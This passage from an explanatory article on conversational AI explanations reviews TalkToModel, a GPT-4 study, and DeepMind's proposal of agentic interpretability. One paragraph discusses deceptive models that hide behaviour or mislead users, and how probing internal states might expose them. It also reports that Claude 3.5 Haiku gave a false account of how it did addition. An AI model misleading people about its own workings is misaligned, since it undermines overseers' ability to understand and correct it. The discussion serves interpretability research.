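The researchers suggest that the explanations created an illusion of explanatory depth, in which people believe they understand something better than they do. Participants may also have made an unsupported inference, like those in the interviews about Alex. An explanation of why the AI considered an applicant creditworthy does not show that the applicant is creditworthy, and a convincing conversation makes this easy to forget. The results don't show how much of GPT-4's effect came from its fluent wording, because participants could also ask it their own questions. The GPT-4 group was also not part of the preregistered plan.

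Slack and colleagues found that 73% of health workers would be more likely to use TalkToModel than a dashboard, and about 85% of machine-learning graduate students found it easier to use. Ease of use matters because people may otherwise not use explanations at all, but it doesn't protect them from accepting bad advice.

### A model that teaches its user

In *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (Kim, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025), researchers at Google DeepMind propose that language models take a more active part in these conversations. A model would work out what a person knows and where she is confused, and use this to help her understand the model. Over many turns, it would offer clarifications and suggest things to explore without waiting for the right question. They call this agentic interpretability, as opposed to "inspective" methods that examine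 a model's internals.

A model's picture of the user can be implicit, as when it remembers that she knows nothing about gravitational waves and adapts what it writes. It can also be explicit, such as a diagram of what she has understood so far. An explicit picture, like the Lisp program's list of its assumptions, lets the user or a developer find and correct mistakes in it.

One of the paper's hypothetical examples builds on earlier work in which researchers taught chess grandmasters concepts from the program AlphaZero. A language model acting as a tutor could find out that a player understands sacrifices but struggles with complex positional play. It could then give a name to a concept that human players lack, and set puzzles slightly beyond what the player can solve alone. The paper is a proposal and does not test such a tutor.

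The researchers note several difficulties, including the need for a cooperative model. A deceptive model could leave out important behaviour or mislead the user, so they recommend inspective methods for high-stakes uses such as looking for hidden goals. They also suggest questioning a model while changing its internal states, so that a deceptive model would have to keep its answers consistent with what the researchers see. Contradictions would be worth investigating but would not prove deception. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, gave a false account of how it did addition without any sign that it was trying to deceive anyone. A cooperative model also has to know the truth about itself or have tools to find it.

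Conversation is also an inefficient way to reach a complete explanation, because it covers only what the person asks about and what the model mentions. If the bank's network reacts to postcodes, thousands of customers could have helpful conversations about their balances without anyone discovering this. A systematic search of the network or its decisions would be more likely to find it. A conversation also leaves no finished explanation that other people can examine, so the researchers suggest ending it with a written summary for the user to check.

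Evaluation may be the hardest problem. A person's replies determine what the model explains next, so no two people receive quite the same explanation, and researchers can't easily repeat a conversation or change just one part of it. Kim and colleagues call this "human-entangled-in-the-loop". They suggest using language models as substitutes for people where appropriate, and measuring practical results such as whether developers find faults faster. But a simulated user is useful only if it misunderstands things as people do. For example, one that never mistook a steep curve for an important feature would have missed the main problem in the interviews about Alex.

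The trial of Explanation Navigator evaluated conversations without making them identical. Its researchers randomly assigned people to different kinds of help, let each conversation take its own course, then removed the help and tested everyone on new cases. Researchers could evaluate agentic interpretability in the same way, by asking people to predict what the model would do in situations they had not discussed with it. This would show whether the conversations had helped people understand the model, though not which parts helped.
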